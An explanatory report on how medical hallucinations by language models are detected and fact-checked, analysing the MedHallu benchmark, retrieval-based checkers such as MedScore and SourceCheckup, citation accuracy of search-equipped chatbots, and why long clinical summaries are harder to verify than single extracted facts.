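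The share of errors that come from wrong facts depends on the task. On a general instruction-following test, Zeng and colleagues attribute 11.1% of 3,499 errors to wrong facts and the rest to faulty reasoning. The share from wrong facts is presumably higher for questions about a drug's side effects, which call mostly for recall. A probe that reads the model's hidden states may not help much, because those states may look the same for a fact and a falsehood that the model learned equally firmly.

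A different model can check the answers, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and the checker is also wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, the checker should approve about ten wrong answers. If they share half of their errors, it approves 50. The models probably share some errors because developers train them on much of the same web text and medical literature.

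Models can also adopt falsehoods that someone else supplies. In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put traps such as fabricated medical data and non-existent guidelines into medical dialogues and case reports, and 60 physicians validated the test. The best model, Claude-4-Sonnet, hallucinated 29.1% of the time, and some open-source models more than 57% of the time. The test didn't measure how well models check answers, but a model that relies on a non-existent guideline in its own answer is probably bad at checking another model's answer that cites one.

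### How Pandit and colleagues built MedHallu

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models recognise false medical answers, from memory and with a document. The dataset has 10,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer. The questions come from PubMedQA, a collection of questions made from the titles of research papers. The true answer is the conclusion of the paper's abstract, and the rest of the abstract serves as the document. Experts annotated 1,000 of the questions, and the other 9,000 come from a part of PubMedQA that a program generated.

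The false answers come from a pipeline with little human involvement:

1. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model from Alibaba, receives the question, the abstract, the true answer and descriptions of four error types. It writes an answer that resembles the true one but is wrong, at roughly the same length.
2. Three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each see the two answers without the abstract and pick the more accurate one. The false answer survives if it misleads at least one of them. It counts as easy if it misleads one, medium if it misleads two and hard if it misleads all three.
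3. An entailment model checks that the two answers differ in meaning. It scores how strongly each follows from the other, and the smaller of the two scores must be below 0.75.
4. If an answer fails, a program called TextGrad suggests improvements and Qwen2.5-14B tries again. If about five attempts produce nothing usable, the candidate most similar to the true answer goes into the dataset as an easy item.

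These are the four error types, with Pandit and colleagues' own examples. The last column is the share that one detector, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, recognised:

| Error type | Question | "Hallucinated" answer | Is the statement true? | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the question | Does high-dose vitamin C improve survival in sepsis? | Vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immunity and collagen synthesis | Yes | 68.8% |
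| Incomplete information | How does penicillin treat strep throat? | Penicillin kills bacteria | Yes | 54% |
| Wrong mechanism or pathway | How does aspirin reduce inflammation? | Mainly by blocking calcium channels in immune cells | No | 68% |
| Fabricated methods or evidence | How successful is ACL reconstruction? | 99.7% in 10,543 patients, with gold-infused grafts | No | 76.6% |

Misinterpretation accounts for 76% of the dataset and fabrication for 0.5%, or about 50 items. The 76.6% for fabrication is therefore a rough figure.

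### Scores with and without the abstract

Each detector had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated. In one condition it had only the question and the answer, and in the other it also had the rest of the abstract. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Detector | All items, from memory | All items, with abstract | Hard items, from memory | Hard items, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
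| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.446 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.515 | 0.838 | 0.347 | 0.758 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.676 | 0.556 | 0.661 |
| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.797 | 0.264 | 0.707 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.483 | 0.423 |

Pandit and colleagues report that the average for general models other than GPT-4o rose from 0.533 without the abstract to 0.784 with it. (The nine scores in their table average 0.554 and 0.789, a similar rise.) The average for four models with extra medical training rose less, from 0.522 to 0.660. They write that every model benefited, but their table shows OpenBioLLM getting worse. Its precision without the abstract was 0.490, so it may have been doing little more than guessing from the start.

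The scores from memory are even weaker than they look. Each question has one true and one false answer, so roughly half of the answers a detector checks should be hallucinated. A program that flagged every answer would then have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. Of the models Pandit and colleagues tested from memory, only GPT-4o had a higher F1 overall, and its F1 on hard items was below 0.667.

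Very different detectors can also have similar F1 scores. GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-3B score almost the same from memory, 0.607 and 0.606. These scores and their precision, 0.772 and 0.495, imply that GPT-4o mini caught half of the hallucinated answers with fairly few false alarms, while Qwen2.5-3B caught 78% by flagging most of the answers. With equal numbers of true and false answers, GPT-4o mini would be right about 68% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 49% of the time, no better than chance. Pandit and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-3B's F1 as a sign that size doesn't determine detection ability, but it's poor evidence for that.

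The same arithmetic gives GPT-4o a recall of about 0.75 from memory and 0.87 with the abstract. Without the abstract, it would miss about a quarter of the hallucinated answers.

### What the abstract adds

The improvement with the abstract doesn't show that a web search would help as much, because the true answer came from the abstract and a detector that has it can check the answer against its source. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a small entailment model given the same material separated true from false answers on hard items about as well as larger language models did with detailed checklists written from the abstract. Much of the gain seems to come from reading ability.

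A search tool, by contrast, has to find the right paper among millions and may also return papers that disagree with it. So the rise from 0.737 to 0.877 is best treated as an upper limit on what search could add for GPT-4o on these questions. A better way to test the effect of evidence is to keep the answer fixed and change the source, as the fact-checking system MedScore does.

MedHallu is also an odd test of general medical knowledge. One question is whether mitochondria help remodel the leaves of the lace plant. The "true" answer describes a study's results and adds that, to the researchers' knowledge, this is the first report of its kind. A doctor couldn't confirm that from memory or with a pharmacology textbook.

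Farrow and colleagues had three language models sort the true answers to the 1,000 expert-annotated questions. By majority vote, 510 of the answers made sense only with the abstract, because they used phrases such as "our findings" or "the intervention". When one model sorted the false answers, only 71 of 1,000 depended on the abstract in this way. A rule that flagged every answer except those that refer to a study would catch 929 false answers and raise 490 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.77. This rule uses no medical knowledge, yet it scores higher than GPT-4o does from memory, although the comparison is rough because GPT-4o's score covers all 10,000 questions. There is no evidence that GPT-4o used this cue, but a high score on MedHallu doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows medicine.

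Even an answer that can be understood on its own is the conclusion of a single study. A detector trained on a later, larger trial with the opposite result might reasonably reject the answer and be marked wrong. Statements made from medical exam questions mostly avoid this problem because they test settled facts.

### Are the "hallucinated" answers false?

Penicillin does kill bacteria, so a check for truth should pass that answer even though it explains little about strep throat. It should also pass the answer about vitamin C, because both answers are poor but neither contains a false statement.

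The pipeline lets such answers through by design. Suppose the full answer is that penicillin kills the bacteria that cause strep throat by stopping them from building their cell walls. "Penicillin kills bacteria" follows from the full answer, but the reverse isn't true. The smaller of the two entailment scores is therefore low, and the short answer passes the check. The check only establishes that the two answers differ in meaning, so an answer can pass without being wrong.

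Pandit and colleagues conclude from the 54% in their table that incomplete answers are the hardest hallucinations to detect. Another explanation is that the detector was sometimes right to accept them. The fallback rule may also add mistakes, because it picks the rejected candidate closest to the true answer, and that candidate may have been rejected because it meant the same thing as the true answer.

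Most of MedHallu's false answers are probably real falsehoods, though an unknown number are only incomplete or beside the point. Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score answers on separate criteria, and most of the difference between true and false answers came from factual accuracy and agreement with guidelines. Relevance and completeness contributed little. Relevance should have mattered much more if three-quarters of the false answers were true but irrelevant, as the vitamin C example might suggest.

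### Hard items and shared errors

MedHallu labels an item "hard" when all three filter models picked the false answer. These models were also among the detectors in the main test, so their low scores on hard items are partly a result of how the items were selected. Gemma-2-9B's score of 0.347 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a fresh set of questions. Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote the false answers, was also tested as a detector.

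Models that took no part in the vote also scored lower on the hard items. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, fell from 0.679 on easy items to 0.372 on hard ones, nearly as steep a drop as Gemma-2-9B's. GPT-4o fell from 0.844 to 0.625. If different models made independent errors, the answers that misled GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Qwen shouldn't have been especially difficult for Llama.

Farrow and colleagues' retest points the same way. They kept only the 490 questions whose true answer makes sense without the abstract. Three models then scored each answer separately against 12 general criteria, such as medical accuracy and relevance, with no document. The table gives the share of pairs in which the true answer scored higher, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance:

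| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.933 | 0.863 | 0.641 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.757 | 0.662 | 0.397 |

On hard items, Qwen3-14B gave the false answer the higher score in 46.7% of pairs and the true answer the higher score in 26.2%, which is worse than choosing at random. This may be partly because Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the false answers. When the models instead used the checklists written from the abstract, their scores on hard items rose to 0.792, 0.767 and 0.736, and the weakest model improved most.

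This is fairly good evidence that models fail on the same items, but a shared false belief may not be the reason. Farrow and colleagues observe that false answers to hard questions tend to be stated confidently and to score higher on broad criteria such as relevance and completeness. The models may share a bias towards confident prose. Some hard questions may also be difficult for anyone, because the true answer is one study's surprising result. In all these cases a hospital faces much the same problem, because a second model is likely to approve many of the first model's most convincing mistakes.

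### Later results on MedHallu

Pandit and colleagues' models date from 2024 and early 2025, and even GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025. Results for newer systems are patchy. *CareGuardAI* (2026), an April paper on safety checks for patient-facing chatbots, tested a detector on a small set of 200 MedHallu samples. It reports an F1 of 0.785, only slightly better than GPT-4o's original score. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one, was 0.77. The detector caught invented mechanisms reliably but was less sensitive to errors that fitted their context.

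The *MedHELM MedHallu* page from AIMS, a Stanford research group, suggests more progress. It covers 13 models on 2,000 answers and marks the test as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. This is less reassuring because the true answers are so easy to recognise by their style.

The quality of the underlying questions may also be a limit. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 30 medical tests that includes MedHallu. A practising physician reviewed samples from PubMedQA and three other question sets for the paper. Across the four sets, the physician found many malformed or ambiguous questions and some clinically misleading answers. Warner and colleagues also noticed that some new models can correct poor reference answers, which means a better model can lose points for a correct answer.

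### Letting a detector answer "not sure"

A pharmacist who doesn't know whether two drugs interact can look it up. The nearest equivalent for a detector without a document is to decline to give a verdict. Pandit and colleagues added a "not sure" option to the prompt, still without the abstract:

| Detector | F1, verdict required | F1, "not sure" allowed | Share still answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.795 | 33.9% |
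| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.762 | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.553 | 0.693 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.666 | 98.4% |
| UltraMedical-8B (medical) | 0.619 | 0.585 | 69.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.488 | 99.7% |

GPT-4o's F1 rose by about six points when it could decline to judge an answer, but it gave a verdict on only 339 of every 1,000 answers, which would leave 661 for a person to check. The two F1 scores also cover different questions, and the ones GPT-4o judged when it could decline were probably easier. Testing whether abstention improved its judgement would require its score on those same answers when it could not decline.

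GPT-4o mini gained about as much while declining only 1.6% of the time, too rarely to explain the whole gain. Its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668, while its recall, calculated from precision and F1, rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The new prompt evidently made it flag more answers. At least for this model, most of the apparent benefit of "not sure" came from changes in its verdicts.

GPT-4o seems to refuse more often when it lacks evidence. When the abstract was added to the prompt, the share of answers it judged rose from 33.9% to 95.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B's share rose from 27.9% to 87.0%. This is roughly how a cautious checker should behave. OpenBioLLM gave a verdict almost every time with or without the abstract, and its F1 was below 0.5.

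## Checking the same answer against different sources of evidence

A detector that isn't given a source document can search the medical literature and check the claim against what it finds, rather than rely on memory. The verdict then depends on the search as well as the claim, so the same set of answers can be judged almost entirely true or more than a third false.

### Finding evidence and reading it

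A checker of this kind works in three steps:

1. It turns the claim into a search query. Often the query is simply the claim itself.
2. A retriever, the search component, compares the query with a large collection of passages from papers, guidelines and textbooks. It usually converts the query and the passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.
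3. A judge model reads the claim together with these passages and decides whether they support it.

A true claim can fail at any of these steps. Suppose an answer about azithromycin contains the claim "It can affect your heart rhythm". The query doesn't name the drug, so the search may return passages about caffeine or thyroid disease. If the query does name azithromycin, the closest passages may be about pneumonia and never mention the heart. Even if the search finds the right passage, the judge can misread it.

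Chatbots that search before they answer use much the same method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, and the most detailed evidence on retrieval errors comes from them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B handled 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, a biomedical retriever called MedCPT fetched 16 passages from a collection that included PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer must contain.

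| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage at all | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that some passage supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

The exam-style questions probably did worse because they are full of medical history and symptoms, which give the retriever many details to match besides the relevant ones.

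If a checker had used these passages to judge the essential statements and counted every unsupported one as false, it would have rejected about two-thirds of them, even though they come from the reference answers. A real checker should do better, because it can search for one claim at a time instead of a patient's whole question. But the figures show how easily a checker could label a true claim false because its search found no support.

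The models were also poor at selecting relevant passages from those they had. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. Even so, 95.2% of its statements that cited an irrelevant passage were correct, compared with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. For Llama, the difference was larger, 85.5% against 93.8%. Many of GPT-4o's correct answers apparently came from its training, with loosely related citations attached. Some of the passages judged irrelevant may still have supported the statements that cited them, since the experts judged relevance only against the essential statements.

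Overall, search made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers without any factual error fell from 68% to about 62%. Kim and colleagues then combined a filter that removes irrelevant passages with a second search that uses the model's first answer as the query. Compared with answering without search, this raised accuracy on one set of exam questions by up to 12 points for Llama and up to 3.4 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o gained nothing on three easier sets. Using the first answer as a query could also be risky for a fact-checker, because if that answer is wrong, the search may find passages that share its mistake.

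*Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combined five datasets into 14,274 pairs of a claim and an article, where the article supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't contain enough information. Even when given the article, large models from Llama-3.3-70B to GPT-5 agreed with the label only 72% to 74% of the time on average.

Some of these disagreements are not errors by the judge. In one pair, the claim lists four treatments that reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, and the article covers only two of them. The reference label is "not enough information", while Med-V1, the small model that Jin and colleagues trained for this task, answered "partial agreement", and both answers are defensible. Trained people also disagree. On a separate set of 100 pairs, three annotators with biomedical training chose between support, neutral and contradiction, and their individual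 answers matched the consensus they later reached on 73, 75 and 78 pairs.

### How MedScore splits an answer

MedScore is a fact-checking system for free-form medical answers. A language model splits each answer into claims, a judge decides which are true, and the factuality score is the share judged true. MedScore was tested on 300 answers built from doctors' replies to patients on Reddit, with the same claims checked against several kinds of evidence.

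Earlier systems such as FActScore and VeriScore also split text into claims, but MedScore's instructions are written for medical advice, where much depends on the patient. Its developers report that MedScore produces fewer invalid claims than FActScore and misses fewer medical claims than VeriScore. The faults they describe include lost conditions, vague references and unverifiable narrative.

To see what these faults do, imagine that a doctor writes: "If you already have a long QT interval, azithromycin is risky. It shows up on an ECG. I had a patient last month who did fine on doxycycline instead." (Doxycycline is another antibiotic.) A careless split could produce these claims:

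| Fault | Claim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lost condition | Azithromycin is risky. | The doctor said this only about people with a long QT interval. |
| Vague reference | It shows up on an ECG. | "It" could be almost any heart problem, so many passages will seem to support the claim. |
| Unverifiable narrative | A patient did fine on doxycycline last month. | No published paper could confirm or refute this. |

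The first claim may fail a check even though the doctor's sentence was correct. The second will probably pass a literature search whatever the doctor meant. The third will fail a literature search but pass a comparison with the doctor's reply. Errors in splitting a reply into claims can therefore raise or lower a score, and readers can't tell which happened from a single percentage.

A better split would mention the QT interval in the first two claims and omit the third. How much better MedScore is at splitting answers remains uncertain, because the detailed annotation of claim quality covered only three answers. That sample shows that the faults occur in medical text, but it is too small to estimate how common they are.

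### Four scores for the same claims

These are the shares of MedScore's own claims that counted as true under four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Claims counted as true |
|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM's memory | 95.1% |
| The original doctor's reply | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o's memory | 70.5% |
| Retrieved medical literature | 63.0% |

The highest and lowest scores are 32 points apart, although the answers and the method of splitting them are the same.

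The first and third rows are both knowledge checks, but their scores differ by almost 25 points. Claims that OpenBioLLM, a model with extra medical training, accepted and GPT-4o rejected must therefore make up at least about a quarter of all claims. Leniency seems a likelier explanation than better knowledge. Answers based on doctors' replies should be mostly right, so OpenBioLLM's higher score could be closer to the truth, but a model that approved everything would score 100%, and these answers contain few known falsehoods that would reveal the problem. MedHallu does contain known falsehoods, and an 8-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM did little better than guessing on it.

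GPT-4o may also have rejected too many claims. A claim such as "Your blood results are reassuring" can't be judged without the results, and a cautious model might well reject it.

The 93.4% comes from a source check, so it measures how closely the answers follow the replies they were built from. The other 6.6% presumably consists of material added while building the answers, claims distorted by splitting, and errors by the judge.

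Against retrieved literature, the score drops by 30 points. The doctor's reply supports some of the missing claims, such as advice to send the clinic a photo of a rash, but no paper could confirm them. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) found a similar problem when clinical experts verified medical claims from social media. The experts had trouble connecting the claims to clinical trials, and many claims were too vague to have one clear meaning. The paper argues that fact-checking should be a conversation, in which a checker could presumably ask who azithromycin is supposed to be risky for before giving a verdict.

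Other claims probably failed because the search missed the right passage. MedScore retrieves passages with MedCPT. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts found no relevant passages in MedCPT's results for 31% of questions. MedScore counts a claim without supporting passages the same way as a claim that the literature refutes.

A factuality score can be low because the chatbot is wrong or because the search misses supporting evidence. Suppose 94 of a chatbot's 100 claims are true, but the search finds support for only two-thirds of the true ones. The factuality score is then 63%. A chatbot with only 63 true claims out of 100 would get the same score if the search found support for all 63, even though it is wrong more than a third of the time.

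The share of true claims could also be below 63.0%, because vague claims can be wrongly counted as supported. The four scores alone aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed. Doctors would have to read a sample of the rejected claims and sort them into claims that are false, claims that can't be verified, and claims whose supporting evidence wasn't found.

### Checking the sources an answer cites

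A checker can avoid the search altogether if the answer comes with references. It then has to open each cited page and see whether the page supports what the answer claims. SourceCheckup, a system from Stanford University, automates this. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article by members of the research team, describes how it works:

1. A language model writes medical questions based on three kinds of text: patient pages from the Mayo Clinic, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
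2. The chatbot under test answers each question and gives its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into statements.
4. GPT-4 compares the statements with the cited pages. A statement counts as supported if at least one source in the same answer backs it.

The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. Physicians reviewed hundreds of these pairs to check GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

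Four of the five models invented a significant share of their links. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web first, did not, but up to 30% of its statements lacked support from any cited source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10% of answers from Gemini Pro, then a new model, were fully supported.

The two GPT-4 figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. If the unsupported 30% of statements were spread randomly, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, but more than half of the answers were fully supported. For questions based on Reddit posts, for example, only 30% of GPT-4's answers were fully supported. These questions often have no settled answer and span several areas of medicine. MedScore's answers also come from Reddit, which may be another reason for its low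 score against the literature.

In one of the article's examples, GPT-4 recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, a device that sends current through the heart in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic devices, which send current in both directions and need less energy. But 360 joules is the usual dose for a monophasic device in resuscitation guidelines, so the statement should pass a knowledge check.

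In another example, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups, but the source it cited had concluded the opposite. SourceCheckup counts both statements as unsupported, although the second is clearly worse because a reader who trusted the citation would get a false idea of the evidence.

### Search-equipped assistants in 2026

Invented references have become much rarer since then. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a July test of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. The 720 responses contained more than 7,600 citations of real studies and only 23 references that matched no real publication, all from Claude. Another 3% of citations pointed to a real study but had details wrong, such as the year or the lead author.

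Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know which studies the chatbots find. They took 20 questions from new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts search for all the studies on a medical question and weigh them together, and asked the chatbots for individual studies on each. On average, a response found 39% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included:

| Chatbot | Studies cited per response | Share of Cochrane's studies found | Overlap between repeated runs |
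|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.8 | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 17.3% | 0.56 |

The last column covers only Cochrane's studies. It shows the number of studies that appeared in both runs divided by the number that appeared in either, so 1 would mean identical lists.

An answer can be correct without citing every relevant study, and a patient doesn't need all of them. Nobody asked the chatbots for a complete list, which may explain some of Gemini's low figure. But the differences are a problem for fact-checking. Two checkers that both search the literature may judge a claim on largely different evidence, and even one checker may find different studies from one day to the next. Larger trials were also more likely to be cited. Each doubling of a trial's size raised the odds of its being cited in at least one response by 50%. Large trials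 usually deserve more weight, but the evidence for a claim about a rare disease may come entirely from small ones.

Better references don't guarantee better support for the claims that cite them. When Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to compare claims with the articles cited for them, GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4o but hallucinated at a similar rate. The citation instructions in the prompt made a large difference. People also cite articles that don't support their claims. Med-V1 flagged citations in clinical practice guidelines, and when Jin and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand, a significant proportion didn't support the guideline's statement.

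Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared whole answers with Cochrane's conclusions. They put 268 questions to three services that the public and doctors already use: Google AI Overview, Google AI Mode and OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians. A judge model labelled each claim in an answer as supported by the Cochrane review, contradicted by it or not supported, which here means that the review neither backs nor contradicts the claim. Their precision score multiplies two numbers:

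precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

An answer with six supported claims, three not supported and one contradicted scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers.

| Service | Precision | Recall | Answers with at least one contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 59% |
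| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 50.8% |

These results are poor, especially since all three services could have found the Cochrane review itself. The last column may exaggerate the problem, though, because an answer can contain dozens of claims and one wrong label is enough to put it in that column. If the judge mistakenly marked 2% of claims as contradicted, 45% of answers with 30 claims would contain at least one such mark. The labels are also hard to get right. Two doctors who labelled claims by hand agreed on 69% of them (kappa 0.52) and took about six minutes per claim.

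Scores also depend on which sources a system can read. Jung and colleagues ran several research agents, which search many times before answering, with and without a filter that hid the Cochrane reviews. The best agent in the first group, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.508 without the filter and 0.337 with it. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, reached 0.411 with the filter. Similarly, MedHallu's abstracts helped detectors because they came from the papers that supplied the true answers.

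Finding evidence may no longer be the main difficulty for such agents. Jung and colleagues read 20 logs closely and found errors in combining the evidence in 18 of them, such as overstating findings reported as very uncertain, and errors in searching for or choosing sources in 6. Kim and colleagues had found serious problems with the search, but their retriever ran one query per question, whereas an agent can search again when the first results are useless.

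### What a factuality score means without its evidence

Two companies could test identical chatbots on MedScore's 300 answers and truthfully advertise factuality scores of 95% and 63%. The first score would mean that a lenient model rejected few claims, and the second that a particular search found supporting passages for 63% of them. Some scores labeled "factuality" measure fidelity to a source document instead of truth, so a buyer can't tell what a score measures unless the company names the evidence it used.

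The results also depend on how a system classifies claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The doctors in Jung and colleagues' study labelled 54 of 129 claims as supported, 19 as contradicted and 56 as not supported. A system that recognises only "true" and "false" would label 58% of these claims false, although the Cochrane reviews contradict only 15%. The other 43% may include both invented statements and correct ones that the reviewers had no reason to mention, and telling them apart requires checking other sources.

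Even a supported claim may rest on weak evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. SourceCheckup deals with the first two. Adequacy depends on the type of study, its age, the people it covered and the standing of its publisher. A small study in healthy volunteers could fully support the sentence "azithromycin did not lengthen the QT interval" and still be a bad reason to prescribe the drug to someone with heart disease.

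A usable report would state which collection the checker searched and when, which retriever it used, how many passages the retriever returned, and which model judged them. It would give separate figures for claims the evidence supports, claims it contradicts, and claims for which the search found nothing useful. Having a doctor review even 50 claims from the last group would show whether the chatbot or the search was at fault.

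## Why a long summary is harder to check than a short extracted fact

A detector that checks text against a patient's record already has its evidence, so it doesn't need to search the literature, but longer text is still harder to check. A hospital program might extract one detail from the record, such as how long a patient took an antibiotic, or write a one-page summary of the entire stay. The summary needs more checks, and some of them involve several sentences at once.

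### Checking one extracted fact

Suppose a program reads the invented note about the woman with pneumonia and extracts "currently takes metformin". A careful reader would check it like this:

1. Find the passage. Only one sentence in the note mentions the drug: "We stopped metformin on admission because of kidney injury."
2. Match the patient. In a real record, the metformin might be her mother's and appear under family history.
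3. Match the time. She took metformin before she came in, but the claim is about now.
4. Look for negation. "Stopped" reverses the claim. "Never took" would do the same, and "consider starting" would leave it without support.
5. Compare the value. This claim has no number, but "ceftriaxone for seven days" would fail here because the note gives five.

A program that only looked for matching words would pass the claim, since the note does contain "metformin".

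*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) turns these steps into a data format. It writes each claim as p = (e, a, v, t), where the letters appear to stand for an entity, an attribute, a value and a time. For example, one claim could be (ceftriaxone, duration, five days, this admission). The program compares each claim with the matching entry in the patient's record and labels it "Supported" or "Not Supported".

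A checker can also compare degrees of certainty. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses a checking prompt that counts a claim as contradicted if its value, drug or level of certainty differs from the reference. If the note lists "possible kidney injury", the claim "she has kidney injury" would fail. A claim that hedged a definite finding would also fail.

### Checkers that cite and explain

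An entailment model learns from many labelled document-claim pairs to reduce all these steps to one number, P(y = 1 | document, claim), the probability that the document supports the claim. For "currently takes metformin" it might return 0.03, which is a useful warning, but a doctor can't tell from it where to look.

HallOumi, a model from the company Oumi (2025), gives a verdict on each sentence of a text, along with a confidence score, the relevant source sentences and a short explanation. For the metformin claim, it should cite the sentence containing "stopped", so that a doctor can check the claim without rereading the record.

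On Oumi's own test of 2,089 items, HallOumi had a macro-F1 of 77.2%, against 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 58.8% for Llama 3.1 405B. Oumi had produced the labels using Llama 405B, with an example in the prompt and some human help, and a linguistic expert agreed with 94.5% of a sample. Llama 405B therefore scored badly against good labels it had helped to make, which suggests that the prompt or the human help made a large difference. The ranking may depend on the prompts as much as on the models.

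FaithLens also explains its verdicts. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, describe how they trained it:

1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, reads a document and a claim from public training data and writes its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. If the verdict doesn't match the existing label, the example goes.
2. An explanation stays only if it makes a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more confident of the correct label.
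3. An example stays only if showing it to the small model helps with at least half of a varied set of other examples. The three filters together cut about 52,000 examples to 28,000.
4. The small model learns from the examples that remain and then practises. It earns one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation leads an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict.

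Across 12 tests, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4%, compared with 56.3% for Llama before training and 86.1% for GPT-5.2. The difference from GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but FaithLens is much cheaper. Checking 1,200 items cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. None of the 12 tests uses patient records.

The explanations are harder to evaluate. An explanation such as "the document doesn't support this" could earn the third point without identifying any evidence. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate explanations only when the verdict was right, so the ratings don't cover persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts, which would do the most harm in a hospital. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) notes that researchers rarely measure whether the part of a text that a detector marks as most suspicious contains the error, partly because few medical texts have their errors marked.

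### The same note as a five-sentence summary

Here is a summary of the invented note with one altered detail:

> A 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes came to hospital with pneumonia. She received ceftriaxone for five days. Her doctors chose azithromycin because it does not affect the QT interval. She then developed kidney injury, so they stopped her metformin.

The error is the word "then". In the note, the doctors stopped metformin on admission because of kidney injury, so she already had the injury when she arrived. The summary puts it after the antibiotics. Another doctor might blame the ceftriaxone and add a bad reaction to her record that never happened. (The azithromycin claim matches the note, so it doesn't count as an error here.)

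A checker that reads one sentence at a time will probably miss this error. The note does mention kidney injury, so the checker can't tell that "she then developed kidney injury" is wrong without working out what "then" refers to. The summary's last sentence also depends on the one before it, which is needed to work out what "this" means.

Checking a claim about order or cause also takes more evidence than checking a dose. A reader has to compare the dates of two events to check their order, and needs both events and some sign that one led to the other to check cause. In the invented note, the word "because" is that sign. A real record may only show a raised kidney test result on one page and that metformin was stopped on another, so the reader has to infer the connection.

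In a real hospital stay, the evidence would also be scattered across the record. The first dose of ceftriaxone would be on the drug chart, the kidney tests among the laboratory results, and the reason for stopping metformin in the admission note. A checker that retrieves only the passage most similar to "she then developed kidney injury" might find the test result but miss the drug chart entry showing when the antibiotic was started.

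Finally, the summary makes about a dozen claims, counting generously, including her age, her diabetes and the length of the ceftriaxone course. Only the claim about the order of events misstates the note, so a judge that gives the whole text a single rating could easily call it "mostly accurate".

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a detector checks each claim separately and wrongly flags a correct one with probability f. If these mistakes are independent, a correct summary with n claims gets through without a flag with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

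1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Claims in a correct summary | Chance of a false flag, f = 0.02 | Chance of a false flag, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |
| 12 | 22% | 46% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 60 | 70% | 95% |

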